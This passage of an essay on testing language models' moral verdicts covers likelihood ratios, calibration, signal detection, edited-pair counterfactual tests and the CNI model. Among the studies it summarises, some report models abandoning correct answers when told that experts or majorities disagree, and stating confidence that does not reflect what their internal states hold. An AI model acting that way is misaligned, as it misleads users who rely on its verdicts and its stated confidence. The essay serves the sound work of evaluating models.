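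The rows give the probabilities already mentioned, 98 percent that "wrong" is true and 47 percent that "permissible" is true. Rows are easy to confuse with columns. A company could truthfully advertise that B recognizes 80 percent of permissible acts, even though B's answer "permissible" is more likely to be false than true.

"Permissible" is nevertheless stronger evidence than "wrong". B gives this answer for 80 percent of permissible acts and 10 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. The answer is often false only because permissible acts are rare in this collection. Someone who starts from even odds should be 82 percent confident that an act is wrong after B answers "wrong" (odds of 4.5 to 1), and 89 percent confident that it is permissible after B answers "permissible" (odds of 8 to 1).

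The number of cases of the rarer kind also limits how precisely a tester can measure these ratios. B's false-alarm rate comes from only 100 acts that were not wrong, so its 95 percent margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and the likelihood ratio of "wrong" could be anywhere from about 3.2 to 7.4. Adding another thousand wrong acts to the test would hardly narrow that range.

### When the mix of cases changes

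If b is the share of acts that are wrong, the probability that the verdict "wrong" is true is

b × hit rate ÷ (b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

With the hit and false-alarm rates held fixed, the results for three collections are:

| Share of acts that are wrong | A's truth ratio | B's truth ratio | B's "wrong" is true | B's "permissible" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 98% | 47% |
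| 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 82% | 89% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.81 | 33% | 99% |

A's truth ratio matches the base rate. B's truth ratio is fairly steady, but how well its individual verdicts indicate the truth varies. Suppose an over-scrupulous woman asks B about every small thing she did today, and 90 percent of it was permissible. When B tells her that she did wrong, it is mistaken two times out of three.

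These calculations assume that B judges each kind of act as well in the new collection as in the old one, which may be false. If the wrong acts in the test were thefts and beatings, but those in a hospital are mostly small evasions when talking to patients, B's hit rate will probably drop.

A system may also adjust its answers when someone tells it the base rate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock 2026) tested this by asking six open-weight models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, a question with known answers. The models shifted their odds by less than the stated base rate called for before post-training, but most shifted them by more than it called for afterward. If models respond similarly when giving moral verdicts, a user who tells a model the base rate and then applies the formula herself will count the base rate twice.

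She can't always learn more by asking again. If two "wrong" answers from B were independent given the truth, their ratios would multiply to about 20, raising a probability of 50 percent to 95 percent. But if B always repeats its first answer, the ratio stays at 4.5.

### Discriminating and leaning

B's likelihood ratio reflects both how well it can distinguish wrong acts from permissible ones and how readily it answers "wrong". Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates the two. Psychologists call the ability to distinguish "sensitivity", but this is unrelated to Nozick's sensitivity condition, so "discrimination" is a clearer word here.

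The theory treats a judge as giving each case a score, in this example for how wrong the act seems, and answering "wrong" whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Wrong acts get higher scores on average, but the two sets of scores overlap. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between their averages is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. For B, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same:

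| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of "wrong" | Truth ratio, 90% wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.68 | 0.05 | 13.7 | 0.71 |
| B's own | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.89 |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.93 |

All three versions discriminate equally well, but the lenient version has the best truth ratio and its verdict of "wrong" is the weakest evidence. A school might prefer the strict version if it punishes pupils based on the system's verdict, and the lenient version, which misses very little, if it only sends doubtful cases to a teacher. Some models' tendency to answer "no" is a similar leaning, which developers could in principle correct without making the models discriminate any better.

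Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, measured both kinds of error on a related task. Three language models and nearly 700 human annotators decided whether tweets, news texts and forum comments expressed moral values such as care or loyalty. On average, the models missed 19.4 percent of the values present and people missed 52.7 percent. When a value was absent, the models wrongly reported it 16.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent for people.

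These averages imply a likelihood ratio of about 5.0 for a model's report that a value is present and about 4.7 for a person's, so the two are nearly equal as evidence. Reports that a value is absent differ much more, with ratios of about 4.3 for models and 1.7 for people. Skorski and Landowska correctly describe people as more conservative, but people were also worse at telling whether a value was present, with a d′ of roughly 1.2 compared with 1.9 for models.

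Whether a text expresses a moral value is much easier to check than whether an act is wrong, but the annotators still often disagreed. Skorski and Landowska therefore estimated the correct labels statistically, along with each annotator's accuracy. Their method assumes that annotators are usually right and err independently, so if most of them made the same mistake, it would count that mistake as correct.

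A strong leaning toward one answer can hide good discrimination. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models which of a set of German chat messages an AI had written. No model identified more than 16 percent of the AI-written messages with any of the five prompts he used. But the models also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked a random AI-written message above a random human one 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. This share is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50 percent. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC of only 20 to 34 percent, which means it more often ranked the human message higher. Laubrock points out that a leaning cannot explain an AUC below 50 percent, because it shifts all the answers in the same direction.

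The AUC is also safer than d′ when the two bell curves differ in width. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal widths in all three models he tested across 168,000 trials on factual questions. He also found that raising the temperature changed both the models' discrimination and their threshold, so a tester can't use temperature to adjust caution alone.

### How probable should a ground make a verdict?

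The ground of a verdict may be a better or worse sign of the truth than the verdict itself. William Alston held that a belief is justified if its ground makes it very probable, and by probability he meant a frequency across similar cases, actual or hypothetical.

Comesaña points out in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?* that a ground can leave a claim very probable while counting against it. Suppose 90 percent of the acts in B's collection are wrong, but only 80 percent of those followed by an apology are. Someone who condemns an act because the agent apologized will be right 80 percent of the time, even though the apology is evidence that the act was not wrong, with a likelihood ratio for wrongness of 0.44. A tester who counted only the true verdicts would miss that the apology counts against them.

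In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang argues that a ground should make a claim about as probable as the person is confident. He first rejects two simpler proposals. One requires only calibration, meaning that of all the claims a person holds with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are true, and so on for every other level. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days could announce a 20 percent chance every morning without looking at the weather data. She would be perfectly calibrated, but her confidence would be unjustified whenever the data pointed clearly to rain.

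The other proposal uses the Brier score, the average of

(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster would lose to a colleague who made good use of the data. But on this proposal, nobody with intermediate confidence could be perfectly justified, since only complete confidence in truths and none in falsehoods scores zero. Tang objected that intermediate confidence may be exactly what the evidence calls for.

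Comesaña argues that matching a frequency is not enough for justification either. Suppose a man who knows nothing about trees sees a leaf, and his confidence that it came from an oak happens to equal the share of leaves with that shape that come from oaks. His confidence is not justified, because it matches only by luck. Comesaña concludes that the relevant probability must be evidential, meaning the degree of confidence that is rational given the evidence. He admits that this gives up the reliabilist aim of explaining justification in other terms. It also means that a tester cannot measure the relevant probability by counting cases.

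The objection is convincing about the man's justification, but it does little to undermine the measurement. Comesaña allows that it is rational to match one's confidence to a frequency once one has learned it. A tester who has counted how often a ground accompanies true verdicts has learned that frequency, so she can rely on the ground even if the system she tested could not be justified in doing so.

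### Which ground counts?

*What is justified credence?* illustrates a further difficulty with an urn that holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white. If she considers only the number, 50 percent confidence that the ball is white matches the frequency, but it is absurd because she has also seen the colour. Tang therefore added the condition that the person must not have a more inclusive ground that makes the claim probable to a different degree.

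The condition matters for moral verdicts because one further fact can reverse them. Suppose a doctor who withholds a diagnosis acts wrongly in 90 percent of all cases, but in only 10 percent of cases where the patient asked not to be told. A model that reads about such a request and still answers "wrong" with 90 percent confidence has matched its confidence to the rate for all cases instead of the rate for cases with that request.

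Applying the condition strictly to a language model is impossible in practice. The model's most inclusive ground would be the entire description and everything the model computes from it, and no two long descriptions are alike, so there would be no frequency to measure. Evidence also suggests that models have better grounds than their answers use. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is correct, but that the models' stated confidence is almost unrelated to this information. Laubrock found that a simple classifier trained on models' internal states separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including statements with a negation, while several models without post-training answered poorly.

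Users can see a model's stated confidence, whether it gives the same verdict when asked again, and the reasons it gives, but not its internal states. A tester can treat each of these visible features as a ground and measure how well it predicts a correct verdict.

### Stated confidence

Good calibration alone doesn't make stated confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can get a perfect calibration score by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. If B stated 89 percent confidence in every verdict, it would be perfectly calibrated on the original collection, but its stated confidence wouldn't help distinguish its true verdicts from its false ones. If it stated 98 percent for "wrong" and 47 percent for "permissible", it would be equally well calibrated and far more useful. Its Brier score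 would improve from 0.098 to 0.062.

Either version would lose its calibration in a setting where a different share of acts is wrong. If only half are wrong, B's answer "wrong" is true 82 percent of the time, so a claim of 98 percent would be much too confident. Good calibration on test cases may therefore not carry over to users whose questions have a different mix of correct answers.

Models differ widely in calibration on subjects other than morality. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, precise mathematics, looking up words and matters nobody could know. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than random guessing with chance-level confidence. A high score on a moral test is therefore no reason to trust a model's stated confidence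 of 95 percent.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, examined models' confidence on moral questions. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, two-option questions from ETHICS and two factual tests, then asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured one option. They measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the first word or symbol of its answer, not as any confidence it stated.

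| Correct answers abandoned under misleading pressure | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Answers with a probability above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

High confidence was associated with greater resistance on factual questions but not on moral ones. The comparison between rows is rough because some models may have contributed many more confident answers than others.

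A more serious problem affects the study's main conclusion, that models follow moral pressure equally often whether it points towards the correct answer or away from it. Before any pressure, all nine models scored between 48 and 53 percent on the moral questions, which is about chance. Other researchers have found accuracy above 90 percent on ETHICS with similar or slightly newer models, so Kim and Flanigan's answer key or question format may have been faulty. If the key was unrelated to the correct answers, the labels "helpful" and "misleading" were arbitrary, and we would expect models to comply with both kinds of pressure equally often. The reversals of confident answers are still informative, because counting them doesn't require a correct key. They suggest that a high probability on a moral question is a poor sign that the model will stick to its answer.

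### Agreement across repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times and see whether the verdict changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this for 200 of their forum posts, collecting 15 answers to each post from each model. They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five possible verdicts. A 10 to 5 split between two verdicts scores 0.40.

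The more a model's answers to the original post varied, the more often its verdict flipped when the post changed. In their summary, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report correlations between 0.37 and 0.71, depending on the model. In a stricter analysis, they used separate answers to measure disagreement and to count flips, and found weaker correlations, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. GPT-4.1's answers hardly ever varied, so there was little disagreement to correlate with flips. In their statistical model, raising the entropy of the answers from 0.05 to 0.40 roughly doubled the chance of a flip, from 15–25 percent to 35–55 percent.

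These results concern stability, because the study had no answer key, and a model can be consistently wrong.

With an answer key, a tester could measure how well agreement among a model's repeated answers indicates that its verdict is correct. Suppose the model's most common verdict is correct in 800 of 1,000 cases. Its answers are unanimous in 720 of those 800 cases and in 100 of the 200 where it is wrong. A unanimous verdict is then correct 88 percent of the time, only slightly above the overall 80 percent, while the most common verdict in a split set is correct just 44 percent of the time. For this model, disagreement would lower confidence in a verdict much more than agreement would raise it. The figures would depend on the temperature setting, since a model that always picks its most probable words will usually give the same verdict each time, whether or not it is correct.

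### Stated reasons

The language of an explanation can also suggest confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" and found that models wrote more assertively about posts retold in the third person, the version that changed the most verdicts. They regard this as a serious risk because the wording of the question then affects how authoritative the advice seems. But the increase was 0.082 words per 100, about one extra "clearly" in 1,200 words, which few readers would notice.

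Visible re-checking appears to be a better clue. Three of the models that reason before answering produced 9,831 readable records of their reasoning. When a model reconsidered its conclusion in these records under all three question formats, its verdicts agreed across the formats 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it never reconsidered. The re-checking probably didn't cause the instability, because different models tended to reconsider the same posts. A user who sees a model repeatedly change its mind should take this as a sign that the case is hard, not as evidence that the answer is careful and therefore trustworthy.

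The content of the reasons matters as well. In one example from *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, someone is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across the excuses in the study, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38 percent), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 percent).

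A model that rejects excuses because they mention wrongdoing would be right about the stolen car but would accept a useless excuse that mentions none. This may have happened in another example, where one of the smaller models accepted having walked the dog yesterday as an excuse for not walking him soon, though all the annotators rejected it. A single case is weak evidence, and the researchers warn that stated reasons need not be what caused a verdict. Still, a tester can group a model's verdicts by the reason it gives and compare how often each group is correct. If verdicts with the reason "irrelevant" were right more often than those with "morally wrong", the stated reason would be a useful sign of whether a verdict is correct, whether or not it caused the verdict.

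### When the key records popularity

All these measurements depend on the answer key, and most moral keys record what a majority of annotators thought. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) distinguishes a person's private confidence, the confidence she expresses, a model's uncertainty and the apparent certainty of a group. The last two are hard to tell apart when the key records majority opinion. A model's "90 percent" could be the probability that an act is wrong or the share of people who would call it wrong, and a model that reported the share would score very well.

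Suppose an answer key records the majority's verdict on 1,000 cases. Nearly everyone agrees on 700 of them, and the model matches the majority on all 700 with 100 percent confidence. On the other 300, which are disputed, its confidence is 70 percent and it matches the majority in 210. The model is perfectly calibrated against the key. Suppose also that the majority is right in 90 percent of the agreed cases and 60 percent of the disputed ones, and that the model's mismatches in the disputed cases are independent of the majority's errors.

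| | Stated confidence | Matches the key | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 agreed cases | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 300 disputed cases | 70% | 70% | 54% |

The model is overconfident in both groups, and the test would not reveal it. The 70 errors in the agreed cases are the most dangerous, because the model makes them with complete confidence and nobody who shares the majority's view would think to check them. A model that was 80 percent confident that slavery was wrong would have received a Brier score of 0.64 under an answer key that marked slavery as permissible, while a model that was certain it was permissible would have received a perfect 0.

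In this example, confidence that follows consensus has some value, because the majority is right more often when nearly everyone agrees. A popularity key can't show whether real majorities are like this, which is an empirical and moral question. Majorities can also contradict themselves, as they did about Karl and the trolley when the order of the cases changed. Popularity keys built from the two orders would therefore give opposite verdicts on the same case, and a model calibrated to both would be overconfident about at least one.

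Current models seem to lean towards majority opinion. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's, and found that models matched people well where most people agreed but failed to reflect the range of views where people disagreed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that people often declined to choose between patients when the considerations were closely balanced, while models showed little hesitation. The researchers warn that this may convey more confidence than human decision-makers express. A model could be right to see a difference where people see none, so the finding does not prove overconfidence, but an answer key with no option for indecision would reward the model for choosing anyway.

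A tester can check how much a model's confidence merely predicts popular opinion. For each case, the tester asks the model how likely it is that the act is wrong and, in a separate conversation, what share of people would call it wrong. If the two numbers are nearly always the same, the model's confidence adds little to an opinion poll. If they differ, the tester can look at cases where the majority relied on a factual mistake, such as believing that a patient had consented when the records show she had not. If the model's confidence follows the records in those cases, the model is responding to something other than popularity.

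## Testing whether a verdict changes when the decisive fact changes

System C called an act wrong whenever its description contained the word "secretly", but it got the same scores as System B, which may have been judging the cases properly. To find out whether a system does what C does, a tester can change the fact that makes an act wrong and see whether the verdict changes.

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues called for tests of this kind in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A language model has probably been trained on the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so it may give the right answer without responding to the facts that make that answer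 right. Haas and colleagues propose varying many details in each test question, some morally relevant and others not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### Building an edited pair

An edited pair consists of two versions of a case that differ in one fact on which the correct verdict depends. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's verdicts about surgery depend on consent. A tester could take four steps:

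1. Before running the model, write down which fact is decisive and why. For example, the surgeon did wrong because the patient had refused the operation, and nothing else in the case would make it wrong.
2. Make the smallest edit that reverses this fact. "On Monday she refused the operation" becomes "On Monday she requested the operation."
3. Make a control edit of the same size that should not matter. "On Monday she refused the operation" becomes "On Friday she refused the operation."
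4. Give the model each version in a new conversation with the same settings, and count a change only if the new verdict is correct.

The last clause of the first step is easy to overlook. If the surgeon was also drunk, operating was wrong whether or not the patient agreed, so a model that outputs "wrong" for both versions is correct.

Suppose the tester does this for 200 cases that the model originally judged correctly:

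| | Decisive edit | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| Should the verdict change? | Yes | No |
| Verdict changed | 148 (74%) | 24 (12%) |
| Verdict stayed the same | 52 (26%) | 176 (88%) |

The margin of error on each percentage is about 6 points or less, so chance can't explain the gap between 74 and 12 percent. But some of the 148 verdicts might have changed after any edit at all. If r is the share of verdicts that follow the decisive fact, and the rest change as often as they do after a control edit, then

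0.74 = r + (1 − r) × 0.12

This gives r = 0.62 ÷ 0.88, or about 70 percent. If the control edits had changed 70 percent of verdicts instead of 12, the same 74 percent would have been almost no evidence that the model responds to consent.

C would do badly on this test, because its verdicts changed in only 5 of 100 edited cases. To find out what C responds to, the tester can remove the word "secretly" but keep the secrecy. If "a clerk secretly copies a client's file to sell it" becomes "a clerk copies a client's file to sell it, telling nobody", C will switch from "wrong" to "permissible".

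A more sophisticated version of C might base its verdicts on words such as "refused" and "requested", and it would pass all 200 pairs. The tester therefore needs edits that change the fact without using those words, such as one in which a patient signs the form because the surgeon tells her it is a receipt. She also needs control edits that use the words without changing the fact, such as one in which a patient refused this operation but had requested a different one last year.

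### Changes in the wrong direction

Suppose a model's verdict is that borrowing a bicycle is wrong when the owner agrees and permissible when he refuses. The verdict changes with the decisive fact, but it is false both times. This can't happen in the 200 cases above, because the tester chose cases where the model's verdict was correct. If she had chosen cases at random, she would have to check that each verdict changed in the right direction.

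Even a tester who doesn't know which verdicts are correct can learn something, provided that each edit reverses the correct one. If there are only two possible verdicts, a pair with an unchanged verdict contains exactly one true verdict, and a pair with a changed verdict contains either two or none. Where g is the share of pairs in which the verdict changes,

(1 − g)/2 ≤ truth ratio ≤ (1 + g)/2

When the decisive fact changes, an unchanged verdict guarantees an error, whereas for irrelevant changes it is a changed verdict that does. If g, the share of verdicts that change with the decisive fact, is 74 percent, the truth ratio over both versions is between 13 and 87 percent. The model in the example reaches the maximum because it started with 200 correct verdicts.

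The direction in which a model changes its answers can matter a great deal. When Kim and Flanigan told GPT-4o that experts or most people favoured a particular answer to a factual question, it changed 20.9 percent of its wrong answers under pressure towards the right one, but only 6.4 percent of its right answers under pressure towards a wrong one. A count of all changed answers would not show this more than threefold difference.

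### Holding the method fixed

Nozick saw that his sensitivity condition was too simple as it stood. In his example, a grandmother sees her grandson when he visits and believes that he is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her that he was well, to spare her the worry, so she would have believed it anyway. But she can see perfectly well how he is. Nozick therefore held the person's method fixed:

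if p were false, and S used the same method to decide whether p, S would not believe p by that method

The grandmother passes, because if she had looked at a sick grandson, she would have noticed.

An edit to a case can also change the method a model uses. For example, if an edit introduces the word "overdose", the model may stop judging the case and give the number of a crisis line. The tester can't learn from this reply whether the model's usual way of judging is sensitive to the edited fact, so she should count such replies separately. She should also keep the model's settings the same for both versions. Even with these precautions, the model may use a different method for each version, and deciding whether it does raises the generality problem again.

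Nozick also required that S would still believe p if p were true in slightly different circumstances. Control edits test this condition, while decisive edits test sensitivity. A system that changed its verdict after every edit would meet the sensitivity condition but fail this one.

In *Tracking Truth* (2005), Sherrilyn Roush replaced Nozick's two conditionals with probabilities. On her account, a person who knows that p must be highly likely not to believe p if it is false, and highly likely to believe it if it is true. She also allowed people to know what they deduce from things they already know, which Nozick's conditions sometimes rule out.

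Roush's version suits testing better, because a tester tries many edits rather than finding the single closest situation in which a verdict would be false. In the example, the two probabilities are about 0.74 for dropping a verdict that has become false and 0.88 for keeping one that is still true. The model therefore keeps about 26 percent of the verdicts that have become false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.88 ÷ 0.26, or about 3.4.

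These figures depend on the mix of edits. Suppose 120 of the 200 decisive edits concerned consent and 80 concerned how much harm an act caused. The model might have followed 114 of the edits about consent (95 percent) and 34 of those about harm (43 percent). Its overall rate would still be 74 percent (148 of 200), but that would poorly describe its sensitivity to either kind of fact. The tester should report a separate rate for each.

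### When an insensitive verdict is still a good one

The example of the rubbish chute suggested that people can know something they would have believed even if it had been false. Saul Kripke raised another problem with the district of fake barns. Suppose the fakes can't be painted red, and Henry sees a real red barn. If there had been no red barn there, he would not have believed that there was one, so that belief is sensitive. But if there had been no barn there at all, he might have seen a fake of another colour and believed that it was a barn. On Nozick's account, Henry could then know that there is a red barn in front of him without knowing that there is a barn, which is absurd.

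Moral verdicts can have the same structure. Suppose a model judges that a surgeon violated a patient's refusal and therefore acted wrongly. The model might stop saying that he violated a refusal whenever the patient agreed, but still say that he acted wrongly in some cases where another reason, such as a court order, made the operation permissible. The tester should therefore decide whether she is testing the verdict "wrong" or the more specific claim "wrong for lack of consent".

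An unchanged verdict is stronger evidence of a bad method when the edit is large. Mistakes close to a boundary, as in Williamson's example of the tall man, are only weak evidence. It would be much more worrying if a model that objects to ten years in prison for stealing a bicycle also objected to a small fine in the same words. Testers can make a series of edits from large to small and record which ones change the verdict.

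### From the edited text to the real situation

Edited pairs test only whether a model's verdict changes when the description does, and the description may not change when the facts do. Suppose a user tells a model that a patient refused an operation. If the patient had agreed, the user would have learned this and said so 60 percent of the time, and otherwise would have repeated a colleague's mistaken report of a refusal. If the model changes its verdict 74 percent of the time when the description changes, and never when it doesn't, its verdict would follow the facts only 0.60 × 0.74 = 44 percent of the time.

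Nozick's conditional also concerns the situation in which the verdict would most easily have been false, which may not be the one the tester chose. The surgeon might have acted permissibly because the patient agreed, because the patient was unconscious and dying, or because a court had authorized the operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she can rule out the relevant alternatives. A tester who adopts this idea would write an edit for each realistic way the verdict could have been false. A model that considers only consent would fail the other two edits.

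The smallest edit may produce an implausible situation. If the original says that nurses held the patient down as she struggled, changing "refused" to "requested" leaves a patient who asked for an operation and then fought against it. If a model still condemns the surgeon, that may be a reasonable response to signs that the patient changed her mind. The tester should therefore remove the struggle as well. This makes the edit larger, so the tester should make the control edit larger too.

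Some pairs of cases differ in so many ways that testers cannot tell which difference changed the verdict. *Moral evaluations*, a set of teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, describes a couple who want a child. The husband does not know that he is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. The pair is a good test of whether a model mistakenly condemns both cases, perhaps because they resemble incest. But if the model condemned only the first, it could be responding to the sex, the secrecy or the husband's lack of consent. Testers could separate these by adding a version in which the father donates through the clinic in secret and another in which the husband knows about the sex and agrees to it.

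### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

Psychologists have studied people's moral judgments by systematically editing cases. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that an ordinary trolley problem can't show why someone refuses to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. She may care a lot about the norm against killing, care little about the number of lives saved, or prefer to do nothing. Similarly, people with strong psychopathic traits approve of such killings more often than others do, probably because they care less about doing harm rather than because they care more about saving lives.

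The CNI model separates these influences by comparing answers to four versions of each dilemma. In one set, a hospital director must decide what to do about a student with a rare and contagious virus:

| | Benefits of acting outweigh the costs | Costs of acting outweigh the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids acting | Give her a drug that will kill her but stop a virus that is deadly to children and old people | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
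| A norm requires acting | Send her home for treatment that will save her, and risk spreading a virus that causes stomach cramps | Send her home for the same treatment, and risk spreading a virus that is deadly to children and old people |

C is the probability that an answer follows the consequences. N is the probability that it follows the norm if it does not follow the consequences, and I is the probability of choosing inaction if it follows neither. The model implies that

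C = share who act when benefits outweigh costs − share who act when costs outweigh benefits

(1 − C) × N = share who act when a norm requires it − share who act when a norm forbids it

The first equation compares cases with the same norm, and the second compares cases with the same balance of costs and benefits. Researchers fit C, N and I to all four versions together because real answers never match the equations exactly. People's scores for C and N were fairly stable over a month (correlations of 0.81 and 0.84), but their scores for I were much less stable (0.41).

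The edits don't always work as intended. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* describes a reanalysis of eight early studies. For one of the six original scenarios, about an abduction, the reanalysis found no significant effect of the norm in any study. Readers may have disagreed with the researchers about which norm mattered, so finding no effect when a language model is given that scenario would not show that the model ignores norms.

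### The CNI model applied to language models

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, gave three open models 12 scenarios in four versions each, and asked about every version ten times. The middle columns show how often each model accepted the action:

| Model | Forbidden, more benefit | Forbidden, more cost | Required, more benefit | Required, more cost | C | N | I |
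|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng concluded that norms influenced all three models more than consequences did. Qwen never accepted a forbidden action, whatever the benefits. DeepSeek-R1 accepted forbidden actions far more often than the other two models. Under the CNI model, an estimated 79 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers followed neither the consequences nor the norm, since (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.21) = 0.79. That would be a serious fault on almost any moral view, because nearly all hold that at least one of the two matters.

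The evidence is weaker than it would be with 480 independent answers per model. Wu and Deng set the temperature to zero, and nearly all the acceptance rates are multiples of 1/12, such as 5/12 and 11/12. The models therefore seem to have given the same answer almost every time a version was repeated, which leaves about 12 independent answers per version. When a norm required action, both Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 accepted it more often when the costs outweighed the benefits, the opposite of what concern for consequences would produce. But each reversal is a difference of only two scenarios, and the fitted values don't show either one because C cannot fall below zero.

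The edits for norms and consequences also differ in size. Changing the consequences of the student's virus takes only a few words, whereas changing the norm means replacing giving her a drug with sending her home. N may be higher than C partly because models' judgments change more when more of the text changes. Control edits of both sizes would test this.

*Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* indicates that people respond more strongly to norms when they think about reasons before choosing. Researchers who compare people with models should therefore ask both to give reasons, or neither.

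Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, used the same four versions to study discussion among models. They tested each of six models alone and in groups of two or three copies that discussed each dilemma for six rounds. On separate dilemmas about directly harming one person to benefit others, all six models judged the harm more acceptable after discussion, though the increase for GPT-4.1 was statistically significant only in groups of three.

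On the CNI dilemmas, the only significant change across all the models was greater approval of actions that both respected the norm and produced the best outcome. Keshmirian and colleagues interpreted this as greater sensitivity to outcomes. But C, the measure of that sensitivity, is based on a difference between versions of a dilemma, and approval of one version could also rise because of a greater willingness to act. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to compare the change in approval when the outcome was good with the change when it was bad.

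### Generating new dilemmas

If a test uses famous dilemmas, a model may reproduce verdicts from its training data. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by generating cases from causal diagrams. Each diagram specifies whether a harm is a means to a good outcome or a side effect, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details. Each of the three features has two options, so every scenario has eight versions, and 50 scenarios gave 400 cases.

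In one scenario, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of a place they love. In the first version, this would not happen if she left the park alone, while in the second it would happen anyway because the city has mandated construction. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the change is close to a minimal edit.

A hundred people judged ten of the scenarios. They rated an action an estimated 0.24 points less permissible when the harm was avoidable, and 0.09 points less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect. GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern. People were, if anything, slightly more lenient towards harmful acts than harmful omissions, though Fränken and colleagues had expected the opposite.

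Both models' ratings responded to causal facts in stories they were unlikely to have memorized, but the results don't show whether the responses were the right size. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters if a harm is a means or a side effect, and someone who thinks it doesn't would count the models' response to that difference as an error. GPT-4, which wrote the cases, could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately. A tester who relies on a model to write edited pairs should have people check that the intended fact changed.

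### Context and consequences in newer models

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on variations of 302 dilemmas. In each dilemma, one option breaks a common moral rule, such as not to kill. A consequentialist variation states the benefit of breaking the rule, an emotional one vividly describes the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and a relational one replaces strangers with people close to the agent. The researchers asked about every version 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options.

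Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the relational variation raised their willingness by 12 points, the emotional one by 11 and the consequentialist one by 8. For most models, however, the consequentialist variation had the largest effect. Models that strongly favoured following the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

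It is hard to say whether these shifts are good or bad. In the consequentialist and emotional variations, the researchers tried to change only how prominent the outcomes were, not the outcomes themselves. If they succeeded, the decisive facts did not change, and an ideal judge might have given the same answer. Replacing a stranger with one's child does change a fact, but people disagree about whether it can justify breaking a rule. Newer OpenAI and Anthropic models shifted less than older ones, which could mean that they are harder to manipulate or that they overlook something relevant. Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could make a model more or less sensitive by adjusting its internal activity as it answered. Before using this method, a developer would need to know which shifts were correct.

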